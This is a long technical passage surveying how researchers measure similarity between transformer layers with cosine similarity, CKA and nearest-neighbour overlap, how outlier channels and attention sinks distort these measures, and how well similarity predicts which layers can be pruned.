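LLaDA's early layers look almost identical over stretches of 15 or more. Setting channel 3848 to zero in the calculation lowered the similarity, though the layers remained more alike than Llama's. Removing Llama's largest channel barely changed its similarity map.

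They also deleted the channels from the models themselves. Without channel 3848, LLaDA's accuracy on a small subset of GSM8K fell from 83% to 0%, and it answered by repeating one word. Deleting channel 291, Llama's largest, lowered its accuracy from 83% to 79%. So in LLaDA, the channel that dominates the cosine also strongly affects the output, unlike the rogue dimensions described in 2021. Leaving that channel out of the calculation shows how much the rest of the vector changes, but doesn't show that the model can do without it.

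Conzelmann and colleagues describe the channel as something like a learned constant, but also as an indispensable carrier of information. Deleting the channel can't distinguish between these descriptions, because removing a needed constant also broke Llama-2. Replacing the channel with its average value could distinguish between them.

They attribute the collapse to overtraining of the early layers, whereas the curse-of-depth explanation for similar deep layers is weak training. Their evidence is that the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, where *W* is a weight matrix, have unusually heavy tails in LLaDA's early layers. This means a few eigenvalues are very large, which is supposed to indicate strong learning. The evidence is indirect because it depends on the theory that links such tails to training, but it does show that layers can have high cosine similarity even when their weights don't look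 undertrained.

### Does the training objective make early layers similar?

LLaDA and Llama differ in their training data as well as their objective. To control for the data, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One predicted the next token and the other filled in masked tokens. The second task also required the model to see tokens on both sides of each position, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of this wider context.

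They averaged the cosine over all 16 cells in the block for the first four layers, and did the same for the last four. Four cells in each block compare a layer with itself and must equal 1. Removing them makes the differences larger:

| Model | First four layers, as reported | Without the diagonal | Last four layers, as reported | Without the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 160M | 0.877 | 0.836 | 0.787 | 0.716 |
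| Next-token, 160M | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.829 | 0.772 |

The diffusion model's early layers are more alike and its late layers less alike. It has no channel like 3848, which the researchers expected at this size, so diffusion training can make early layers similar without such an outlier. With one value per cell, it is hard to tell how much of the gap a second training run would reproduce.

Dream-7B provides a different kind of evidence for the same reading. Its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, and trained them on the diffusion objective. Its similarity map still looks almost the same as Qwen's.

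*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, from March 2026, found the same division. Adjacent layers had a cosine above 0.95 in layers 1 to 13 of LLaDA, and neither Dream nor Qwen2.5 had such a plateau. The researchers then skipped the layers with the highest adjacent similarity, never two in a row, and measured accuracy on GSM8K:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
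|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 80% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | 74% | 14% | 26% |
| 6 | 74% | 3% | 4% |

LLaDA's early layers are therefore easier to skip as well as more similar. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its original GSM8K score when no two skipped layers were adjacent, but only 40% when adjacent layers could be skipped. If the early layers really changed their input very little over a span of 15 layers, skipping adjacent ones should have been almost as safe. Channel 3848 may have masked changes that add up over consecutive layers.

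The same researchers checked the lengths of the hidden states in case cosine similarity was missing a change of scale. The lengths were steady through the first 60 to 70% of the layers. This check can't detect an outlier channel, because a constant channel that supplies most of the length would keep the length steady.

### Which tokens enter the average

The first token of a text often becomes an attention sink. Attention weights sum to one, so a head's weight must go somewhere even when no token is useful to it, and in many heads it goes to the first token. The sink token usually has massive activations, and its direction barely changes from layer to layer. In Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, *OrthoRank* (2025) found that the cosine similarity between the sink token's hidden states at two later layers stays close to 1 however far apart the layers are, while for other tokens it falls with distance.

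The first token affects the average similarity more in short texts. If two distant layers have a cosine similarity of 0.3 on ordinary tokens and 1 on the first token, the average is 0.37 for a 10-token prompt and 0.3003 for a 2,048-token text.

Averaging the token vectors before comparing them is far riskier, because one very long vector can dominate the average. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the length of the first token's vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, and the first has a vector of length 3,000 while the others have vectors of length 32 in unrelated directions. The first token contributes a vector of length 23 to the average, and the other 127 together contribute one of about 2.8. Usama and Jung, who averaged over texts of 128 tokens, suspected a similar effect in the four small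 models whose maps had one very large cluster.

Sinks may also explain part of the similarity between deep layers, because a head that attends mostly to one frozen vector adds nearly the same thing to every token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) scores each head by the average attention weight it gives the first token. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, high-scoring heads cluster in the deeper layers, and removing any one of them there hardly changes accuracy on MMLU. Some heads in Llama's early layers also score high, but removing one of those sometimes lowers accuracy.

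Using only the last token, as Gromov and colleagues do, avoids the first-token sink, but the last token can itself be a sink. In Mistral-7B and Phi-2, massive activations also occur on commas, full stops and words such as "and", so a text that ends on one of these tokens could give an unusually high cosine similarity.

### Comparing different prompts

Cosines between different prompts instead measure how much of a hidden state is common to all texts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) compared the last-token hidden states of 10,000 WikiText prompts with one another at each layer. The average cosine hardly changed with depth, staying at about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. An earlier study found that the cosine in Llama rises with depth, but it compared tokens within one prompt. Schulte and Rügamer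 expect a rise within a prompt, because its tokens influence one another at every layer.

These numbers give a floor for the values in a similarity map. If unrelated prompts have a cosine of 0.8, as in Pythia, roughly 80% of the squared length lies along a direction they share. If that part carries over unchanged from one layer to the next, a layer could replace everything specific to the prompt and still have a cosine of 0.8 between its input and output. In Llama the floor would be 0.2.

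### Do the rankings hold on other texts?

When Chen and colleagues chose eight layers of Llama2-7B by cosine similarity, they got layers 22 to 29 on every source of text they tried. Choosing by perplexity gave a different set for each source, with layers 9 to 12, 21, 23, 25 and 27 on SlimPajama and layers 8, 9, 11, 12 and 22 to 25 on C4.

The comparison favours cosine in two ways. The cosine method is limited to runs of eight neighbouring layers, of which a 32-layer model has 25, while the perplexity search can combine any eight layers. The sources also overlap, since about half of the SlimPajama sample came from C4.

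More varied text can change the ranking. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) ordered layers by BI on books and on mathematics problems. In Qwen3-8B and the reasoning model s1.1-7B, the layers ranked first for deletion tended to be shallow ones, such as 1 to 5, on the mathematics problems and layers 14 to 23 on the books. The order in Llama-3.1-8B was stable. Yun and colleagues had found the same seven layers in Qwen3-8B on C4 and WikiText, but both are general prose.

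More samples of the same kind of text would make the estimate for that text more precise, but they would not remove this difference, because which layers matter also depends on the task. Hinostroza and colleagues, using their own measure of layer relevance instead of cosine similarity, found that scores for LLaMA-3-8B began to settle after about 500 samples on each of four datasets.

### Checks before trusting a map

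A researcher should recompute the similarity map without the largest channels and publish both versions. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related statistic by clipping the five highest-variance channels to within three standard deviations. The largest channel held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. For a similarity map, ranking channels by average squared value is better than ranking them by variance, because a large, constant channel inflates the cosine between layers but has almost no variance. The researcher should also redo the ranking at each depth, because the largest channel changes from layer to layer in models like Llama.

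Excluding the first token may not be enough. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B puts its massive activations on the first full stop instead, unless the text begins with the special start-of-sequence marker. It is safer to exclude every token whose vector is many times longer than the median, and to state whether the text included the marker. Numerical precision also matters. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that values in Gemma-3 can exceed the largest number that 16-bit floating point can hold, about 65,500, and become infinite.

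The calibration set should include different kinds of text, such as prose, mathematics and code, with a separate ranking for each kind. Averaging within each text and then reporting the standard deviation between texts shows whether two layers differ by more than chance. Treating every token as an independent sample would make the spread look too small.

A cosine also needs a baseline from mismatched tokens. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for adjacent layers whose updates oppose each other, which it defines as a cosine below −0.1. It tests that cutoff by pairing one layer's update on one token with the next layer's update on a different token. These cosines average −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cutoff lies about three standard deviations below the mean. A similarity map can use an equivalent baseline, comparing each token's state at one depth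 with a different token's state at the next. If that cosine is already 0.8, a value of 0.95 for matching tokens is weaker evidence that the layer did little.

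## What does CKA show that cosine similarity misses?

When all tokens share a large component, such as an outlier channel, the cosine similarity between two layers can stay near 1 even if everything that distinguishes one token from another changes. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the shared component and then compares how the two layers arrange tokens relative to one another.

### Calculating CKA

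Take *n* tokens and write their hidden states at one depth as the rows of a matrix *X*, with one column per coordinate. Let *Y* hold the states of the same tokens at another depth. Linear CKA, the usual version, takes three steps:

1. Centre the states by subtracting from each column its average over the tokens. Call the results $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$.
2. Build a token-by-token matrix for each layer, $K = \tilde X \tilde X^\top$ and $K' = \tilde Y \tilde Y^\top$. The entry $K_{st}$ is the dot product of the centred vectors of tokens *s* and *t*.
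3. Treat each matrix as one long list of *n*² numbers and take the cosine of the two lists.

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{s,t} K_{st}\, K'_{st}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} K_{st}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} K'^{\,2}_{st}}}$$

CKA lies between 0 and 1. Its numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of $\tilde Y^\top \tilde X$, which has one row and one column per coordinate, so a program never has to store the token-by-token matrices. For 128 texts of 2,048 tokens, *K* would have 69 billion entries, while $\tilde Y^\top \tilde X$ has 17 million in Llama-3.1-8B. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a version that processes the data in small batches, for cases where even the hidden states don't fit in memory.

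Centring comes from earlier work on kernel methods, which classify data using matrices of pairwise similarities. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) found that the uncentred score was negatively correlated with accuracy on one classification task, while the centred score rose with accuracy on every dataset.

### Two cases where the measures disagree

Suppose two layers represent four tokens as follows:

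| Token | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) |
| B | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, −1) |
| C | (10, −1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) |
| D | (10, −1, 0) | (10, 0, −1) |

The cosine between the two layers is 100/101, or about 0.99, for every token, but the first layer groups A with B and the second groups A with C. Centring removes the constant 10, so each entry of *K* and *K′* becomes 1 for tokens in the same group and −1 for tokens in different groups. The matrices agree on eight of the 16 entries and disagree on the other eight, so CKA is 0. Without centring, it would be 0.9999.

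The change between the layers has length 1.41, which is 14% of the length of the whole vector but 141% of the length left after centring. Because CKA centres the vectors, it measures the change relative to the differences between tokens, which may be a small part of the hidden state.

In the second case, four tokens lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the next layer turns all of them by 90 degrees. The cosine similarity between each token's old and new vectors is 0. The dot products between tokens do not change, so *K* equals *K′* and CKA is 1. If a researcher deleted this layer, the one after it would receive vectors at right angles to those its weights were trained on, despite the CKA of 1. A single layer rarely turns vectors this far, because the update would have to be 1.41 times as long as the hidden state, but smaller turns can add up over many layers.

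### What CKA ignores, and what it must not ignore

The CKA score between two layers stays the same if one layer's activations are rotated, reflected, uniformly rescaled, or shifted by the same vector for every token. CKA also works for layers of different widths, whereas token-by-token cosine similarity requires equal widths. But the score changes if a layer stretches some directions more than others.

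Some older measures, such as canonical correlation analysis, ignore stretching too, because no invertible linear map changes their scores. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA for neural networks, proved that any such measure fails when the hidden states have at least as many coordinates as there are tokens. The tokens' vectors are then generally linearly independent, and an invertible map can turn any set of *n* independent vectors into any other, so the measure gives every pair of layers the same score. This is a realistic situation, since Usama and Jung averaged each of 512 texts into one vector, and the vectors in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 coordinates.

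CKA avoids this failure but still needs plenty of data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the score approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of samples. If both layers contain independent random numbers, CKA is roughly

$$\frac{d}{n + d}$$

for *n* samples and *d* coordinates. The diagonal entries cause this, because each sample's dot product with itself is positive in both layers. The formula gives 0.093 for 10,000 samples and 1,024 coordinates, and Gahtan and colleagues measured 0.093 in a simulation of that size. For 512 samples and 3,584 coordinates it gives 0.875.

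Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so their chance level is lower. With 250 equally important directions and 512 samples, the chance level would be about 0.33. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares language models with vision models, predicted the chance level from the states themselves. When checked by shuffling which samples were paired, the predictions had a median error below 0.1%. A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal entries, so its chance level is near 0. With 10,000 passages, Gahtan and colleagues got almost the same results from both versions.

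Long vectors are harder to correct for. Each entry of *K* is a product of two lengths, and CKA multiplies entries of *K* by entries of *K′*, so a token of length 100 in both layers counts 100 million times as much as a token of length 1. If one token out of 1,000 has length 100 and stays put, while the other 999 have length 1 and move to unrelated positions, CKA is still above 0.999. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vector reaches 310 times the length of other tokens' vectors at layer 2. Centring does not correct for this, because it removes only outliers that all tokens share. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* also cites work by Davari and others, who found that shifting a subset of the points can change CKA sharply, and that an attacker can push the score up or down without changing what the network does.

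### CKA maps of language models

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) mapped the similarity between layers in BERT and XLNet using about 44,000 tokens, and treated high similarity as a sign of redundancy. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) found blocks of similar layers in RoBERTa and ALBERT. After fine-tuning for particular tasks, the top few layers represented the token used for classification in very similar ways.

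Larger models have blocks of similar layers without fine-tuning. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, compared the layers of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B and found "patch-like" groups in the middle of each model. The first two layers and the last one differed from the rest.

*Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports an extreme case in a 12-layer diffusion language model. The average CKA was 0.808 within layers 1 to 5 and 0.998 within layers 6 to 12, but only 0.162 between layers 5 and 6. The paper interprets the drop as a boundary between two stages and uses it to justify replacing the later layers with one shared block. A massive activation that appeared at layer 6 and stayed constant would produce the same pattern, even if the other tokens' vectors kept changing a lot. Recomputing CKA without the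 longest vectors would distinguish the two explanations.

In April 2026, one researcher published a CKA analysis of Qwen3.6-27B on a personal blog. The model has 64 layers, numbered from 0. The researcher ran the first 100 problems of the GSM8K test set and the first 100 questions of MMLU-Philosophy, computed CKA over the tokens of each generated answer, and averaged the maps for each task. The two maps were nearly identical, with a correlation above 0.97 between corresponding cells. Clustering the GSM8K map gave these phases:

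| Layers | Blogger's label |
|---|---|
| 0–18 | Encoder |
| 19–49 | Reasoning module |
| 50–62 | Decoder |
| 63 | Read-out to the vocabulary |

The clustering produced six groups, and the blogger merged the first three into the encoder. The labels come from another researcher's experiments on repeating blocks of layers, not from the map. The high correlation between tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any two maps in which similarity fades with distance will correlate strongly. Two maps that both followed the residual baseline exactly would have a correlation of 1. Each answer probably supplies far fewer tokens than the 5,120 coordinates of the hidden state, so the chance level may be high. The separate last layer is the best supported of the four phases, since it matches the maps of many other models.

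### Does CKA escape the residual baseline?

Centring does not undo the residual connection. Suppose, as in the baseline for cosine, that each layer adds something unrelated to everything before it, with the same covariance matrix Σ over tokens. After *i* layers the states have covariance *i*Σ, after *j* layers they have *j*Σ, and the covariance between the two sets is *i*Σ, because they share the first *i* updates. For *i* ≤ *j*,

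$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|i\Sigma\|^2}{\|i\Sigma\|\,\|j\Sigma\|} = \frac{i}{j}$$

This is the square of the cosine baseline, √(*i*/*j*). Layers 30 and 31 have a CKA of 0.97 in a network without any redundancy.

The baseline helps in reading one of the larger surveys. Usama and Jung computed CKA maps for 13 models and counted the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8. Non-adjacent pairs outnumbered adjacent ones by 3.6 to 15.9 times, which they present as evidence that similarity is not local. But a 36-layer model has 595 non-adjacent pairs and only 35 adjacent ones, so the ratio would be 17 if every pair passed. The share of non-adjacent pairs that pass is easier to interpret:

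| Model | Layers | Non-adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above | Share | Share in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 555 of 595 | 93% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 376 of 465 | 81% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 125 of 351 | 36% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 128 of 595 | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 158 of 741 | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 114 of 595 | 19% | 15% |

In Usama and Jung's CKA results, the Qwen3 models are only slightly above the baseline, while Llama-3.1-8B is far above it. Cosine similarity gives the opposite order. In the maps of Yun and colleagues, Llama had the lowest average cosine between layers, 0.45, compared with 0.62 for Qwen3-8B. Usama and Jung averaged each text into one vector, while Yun and colleagues compared individual tokens, so we can't attribute the whole reversal to the choice between CKA and cosine.

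Usama and Jung also found that in Qwen2.5-7B the earliest and latest layers fell into one group, separate from the middle layers. The baseline can't produce this, because its similarity only falls with distance between layers. They suggest that growth of the residual stream pushes the late layers back towards the region of the early ones, but they don't test this explanation.

### Effective depth in sixteen models

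Gahtan and colleagues, in a study from September 2026, condense a whole CKA map into one number, the effective depth. (Hu and colleagues use the same name for the layer where updates start to strengthen the stream, which is a different quantity.) Let $C_{ij}$ be the CKA between the outputs of layers *i* and *j* in a model with *L* layers. Their formula averages the CKA of all pairs a given number of layers apart, then combines these averages with weights that reflect how many such pairs there are. This simplifies to

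$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

so effective depth is 1 divided by the average of all *L*² cells in the map, including the diagonal. It is 1 if all layers are identical and *L* if every pair has a CKA of 0.

In the baseline, the average cell is (*L* + 1)/(2*L*), so the effective depth is 2*L*/(*L* + 1). This is below 2 however many layers the model has. Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models on 10,000 passages of educational web text, averaging the token vectors in each passage. The seven models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30:

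| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Baseline | Average cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 0.87 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 1.18 | 1.95 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 0.43 |

Gahtan and colleagues warn against dividing OLMo-2-7B's score of 1.15 by its 32 layers and concluding that the model uses less than 4% of its depth, since even perfectly diverse updates would score only 1.94. They recommend looking at the gap between a model's score and the baseline, and they do not offer the score as a way to choose which layers to delete.

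Fifteen of the 16 models fell below the baseline, so their layers are more alike than unrelated updates of equal size would make them. Gahtan and colleagues then adjusted the baseline to each model's actual update sizes and initial state, but this did not close the gap. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the baseline's predicted effective depth fell below the observed one in all 16 models. The updates of different layers therefore resemble one another, a kind of redundancy that the residual connection doesn't create just by adding updates.

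This resemblance need not come from training. With random weights, Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of about 1.11, lower than after training. Effective depth also rose slightly with training in larger OLMo-2 models, but it fell in the Qwen3.5 models. Among the five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower ratio of effective depth to layers tended to do better on MMLU (a correlation of −0.90). They were also larger, so the correlation doesn't show that similar layers help, but it is evidence against treating a low ratio as a sign of waste.

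Gemma-3-12B was the only model above the baseline, because of its long first-token vectors. Scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging moved it from 17% above the baseline to 34% below, and moved Llama-3.1-8B from 24% below to 41% below. The outlier tokens had made the layers of both models look less alike, whereas they usually raise cosine similarity.

### Does cosine similarity track CKA?

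Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, argue that cosine similarity is enough. They trained a small vision transformer on two image datasets and compared each layer with the last layer. The average cosine similarity followed CKA closely. Their explanation is that CKA differs from cosine similarity mainly by ignoring rotation, and residual connections keep rotation between layers small.

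However, they centred the features before taking the cosine, and most similarity maps of language models use uncentred vectors. In the first example above, centring alone lowers the cosine from 0.99 to 0, the same value as CKA. Their result therefore supports using centred cosine, but not uncentred cosine, as a substitute for CKA.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Across the models Gahtan and colleagues tested, the average of the cosine-based Block Influence and one minus the CKA of adjacent layers had a correlation above 0.97, and on WikiText both measures ranked models similarly by effective depth. But the similarity values differed a good deal. The average cell of the layer-by-layer similarity matrix was about 0.88 with CKA and 0.46 with cosine in OLMo-2-1B, and 0.89 and 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B.

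*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that similarity between LLaDA's layers falls gradually with distance in both CKA and cosine maps. CKA's centring would remove a channel with the same value on every token, so the agreement between the two maps suggests that channel 3848 is not the only reason LLaDA's layers look alike. But if the channel's value varies between tokens, it can dominate CKA too.

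*How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) compared cosine similarity, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap on the same centred states from speech models. All three measures revealed two blocks of similar layers, one covering the first two thirds to three quarters of the stack and the other the last four or five layers. CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap showed the blocks more distinctly than cosine similarity did.

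Sharper blocks don't guarantee a better choice of layers. On Qwen3-8B, Garcia found that CKA selected layer 7 while a test that exchanged layers selected layer 17, and choosing layer 17 did less damage.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at which inputs lie closest together. For each input *t*, find the *k* other inputs with the most similar vectors in layer *i*, and call this set $N_i(t)$. The overlap between two layers is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

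$$\text{overlap}(i, j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{|N_i(t) \cap N_j(t)|}{k}$$

One very large vector can dominate CKA, but it can't dominate a measure that depends only on the order of the distances between vectors. Like CKA, such a measure can compare models of different widths.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the layers of 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by how many nearest neighbours they share. They recorded the last token's vector for 2,048 web texts and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at each layer. Unrelated layers would share about 0.5% of these neighbours. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

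Across the models, neighbours changed with depth, but layers at similar relative depths in different models had similar neighbours. For every pair of models, neighbours overlapped more on average between layers at matching depths than between other layers. The match was not strictly proportional. Early layers of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B corresponded almost one to one, whereas many middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B corresponded to only a few in Mistral-7B.

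These results weaken the idea that the middle layers do nothing, since independently trained models would be unlikely to make the same changes by accident. They don't measure how large the changes are. If many texts are almost equally close to one another, a layer can replace all ten of a text's nearest neighbours, and so have a low overlap with its input, while barely moving any vector.

The choice of text also affects the comparison. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar neighbours at matching depths on web text, but their later layers were much less alike on prompts that test instruction following.

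## Does high similarity predict that a layer can be removed?

High similarity partly predicts that a layer can be removed. Deleting the layers that change the hidden state least does far less damage than deleting layers at random. But similarity ranks the middle layers poorly, and a layer that the model needs sometimes has high similarity. The damage also depends on the task and on whether the model gets any training after the deletion.

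### Deleting the layers with the lowest scores

ShortGPT, a pruning method by Men and colleagues, computes Block Influence for every layer on text from PG19 and deletes the layers with the lowest scores, with no further training. Deleting 10 of the 40 layers in Llama-2-13B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 55.00% to 54.69% in their results table, although their introduction gives the second figure as 52.2%. Over 13 benchmarks, the pruned model kept 92% of the original model's average score.

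The losses were much larger on XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article. The table shows scores before and after the removal of about a quarter of each model's parameters:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | XSum before | XSum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.39 | 43.96 | 19.40 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.00 | 54.69 | 23.45 | 17.59 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 53.87 | 45.77 | 20.82 | 0.04 |
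| Baichuan2-13B | 59.50 | 52.11 | 25.02 | 15.14 |

Llama-2-7B could still answer exam questions almost as well as before, but it could barely summarise. Its average score was still 86% of the original because XSum, the summarisation benchmark, was only one of 13 benchmarks.

Percentages like these also overstate how much performance a pruned model keeps on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. Llama-2-7B fell from 71.26% to 53.02% on HellaSwag, so it kept 74% of its score. But HellaSwag has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, and the model kept only 61% of its accuracy above that level.

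Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many answers change. In their work on streamlining, Chen and colleagues deleted a block of layers chosen by cosine similarity and compared answers on Race-H, a reading test with 3,498 questions. The original model got 1,243 right and the pruned one 1,291, but 305 right answers had become wrong and 353 wrong ones had become right, so correctness changed on nearly a fifth of the questions. The original model had been less confident about these questions than about the others. Chen and colleagues propose a score called stability, the share of questions whose correctness stays the same, with more weight on the questions where the original model was confident.

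Damage from removing layers shows up in perplexity before it shows up in accuracy on exam questions. When Men and colleagues deleted five of the 32 layers from a compressed copy of Llama-2-7B, its MMLU accuracy stayed at 43.17%, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42.

Men and colleagues also compared BI with other ways of ordering the layers for removal. BI did best overall, and Relative Magnitude came close. Deleting layers starting from the deepest did well on MMLU but gave relatively poor perplexity.

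### Deleting one block and healing

Gromov and colleagues delete the single block of layers with the smallest angular distance, then heal the model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4. As they delete more layers, accuracy on MMLU stays nearly flat and then drops abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The point of collapse varies by model family:

| Model family | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapses |
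|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen (7B and 14B) | 20% |

Gromov and colleagues suggest that Qwen collapses early because of the groups of similar shallow layers in its similarity maps. If so, the block with the smallest distance is not always safe to delete.

Healing improved exam accuracy only a little but next-token prediction a great deal. Without healing, the loss on C4 jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, and the model could still predict ordinary text fairly well after its MMLU accuracy had collapsed.

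On two other tasks, GSM8K and HellaSwag, Llama-2-70B got worse as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They considered whether deep layers matter for reasoning or small errors build up when a model has to write many tokens. To separate these explanations, they retested the model on MMLU and had it write out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy stayed flat under pruning, which favours the first explanation. However, the model had less accuracy to lose in this test, since it scored about 43% before pruning, compared with about 69% when it answered directly.

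Gromov and colleagues then tried deleting the deepest layers except the last one, which requires no similarity measurement. Before healing, this did much worse than the similarity-based choice. Accuracy fell quickly towards the level of random guessing, and the loss rose sharply after only a few deletions. After healing, the two methods performed almost equally well. The similarity-based choice kept slightly more accuracy before the collapse, and deleting the deepest layers may have delayed the collapse slightly. So similarity helped find a block of layers that Llama-2-70B could lose without healing, but a little training eliminated most of that advantage.

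To repair the damage, Chen and colleagues instead replace the deleted block with a small network trained to map the hidden state that entered the block to the state that left it. With 25% of the parameters removed, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters kept 93% of their performance on classification tasks and 77% on text-generation tasks.

### How a near-identity layer can decide the answer

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a low BI does not by itself guarantee that a layer can be removed safely. For any labelled dataset and any positive ε, however small, there is a transformer that answers every question correctly and has a layer whose BI is ε, the lowest in the model. Deleting that layer makes every answer wrong.

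A simplified version of their construction has three numbers per hidden state, three layers and two possible answers. The model chooses answer 0 if the first number is larger than the second, and answer 1 otherwise. The correct answer is always 0. With the constants set to 1 and 100, the hidden state changes like this:

| Layer | What it adds | Hidden state afterwards | BI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (embedding) | | (0, 1, 0) | |
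| 1 | 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 100 times the first number to the first number, and −100 to the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The model compares 101 with 1 and answers correctly. Without layer 2, the first number is 0 when it reaches layer 3, and 100 times 0 is 0. The final state is (0, 1, 0), so the model gives the wrong answer. We can bring the BI of layer 2 as close to zero as we like by replacing 100 with a large enough number.

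The construction requires a later layer to amplify the small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. It also requires the other layers to make large changes to numbers that do not affect the answer, so that their own BI is high. In the general proof, which handles any number of answers, layer 2 writes a small signal for the correct answer. Layer 3 amplifies that signal and adds a weak signal for a wrong answer, so the model gives the wrong answer only if layer 2 is removed.

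The third number in this example behaves like an outlier channel. If we leave it out, layer 2 changes (0, 1) to (1, 1), a 45-degree turn with a BI of 0.29. Removing outliers before computing similarity would have revealed this change, though Hinostroza and colleagues note that many moderate irrelevant coordinates could have the same effect as one large one.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not how common the problem is in trained models. Layer 3 of that model makes a small difference in its input a hundred times as large. In Llama-2-7B, the average deep layer passes small changes through almost unaltered, but an average over tokens could hide a few directions that a layer amplifies strongly.

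### How well similarity predicts the damage

Hinostroza and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from trained Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured accuracy on ten datasets, including web text, code, mathematics and common-sense questions. They excluded the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognise as important. This left 28 layers and 280 layer-dataset pairs per model.

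A higher BI tended to go with a larger loss of accuracy in all three models, as expected, but the link was weak. The correlation between BI and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Squaring these correlations shows that BI accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in the change in accuracy.

Some of this weakness comes from the test's design. BI hardly changes between datasets, but the damage does, so no single BI ranking could match all ten. The test also leaves out the edge layers, which are the easiest cases to predict from similarity. It therefore measures how well BI distinguishes between middle layers, which is what someone choosing layers to prune needs to know.

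Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by BI and by measured damage, and found that BI gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This error rate is less bad than it sounds, because a random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The share of cases where the rank was wrong by a wide margin, 53.6%, is a better indication. Sampling noise adds to these errors, since two layers with almost equal damage can easily swap ranks when the test has only a few hundred questions.

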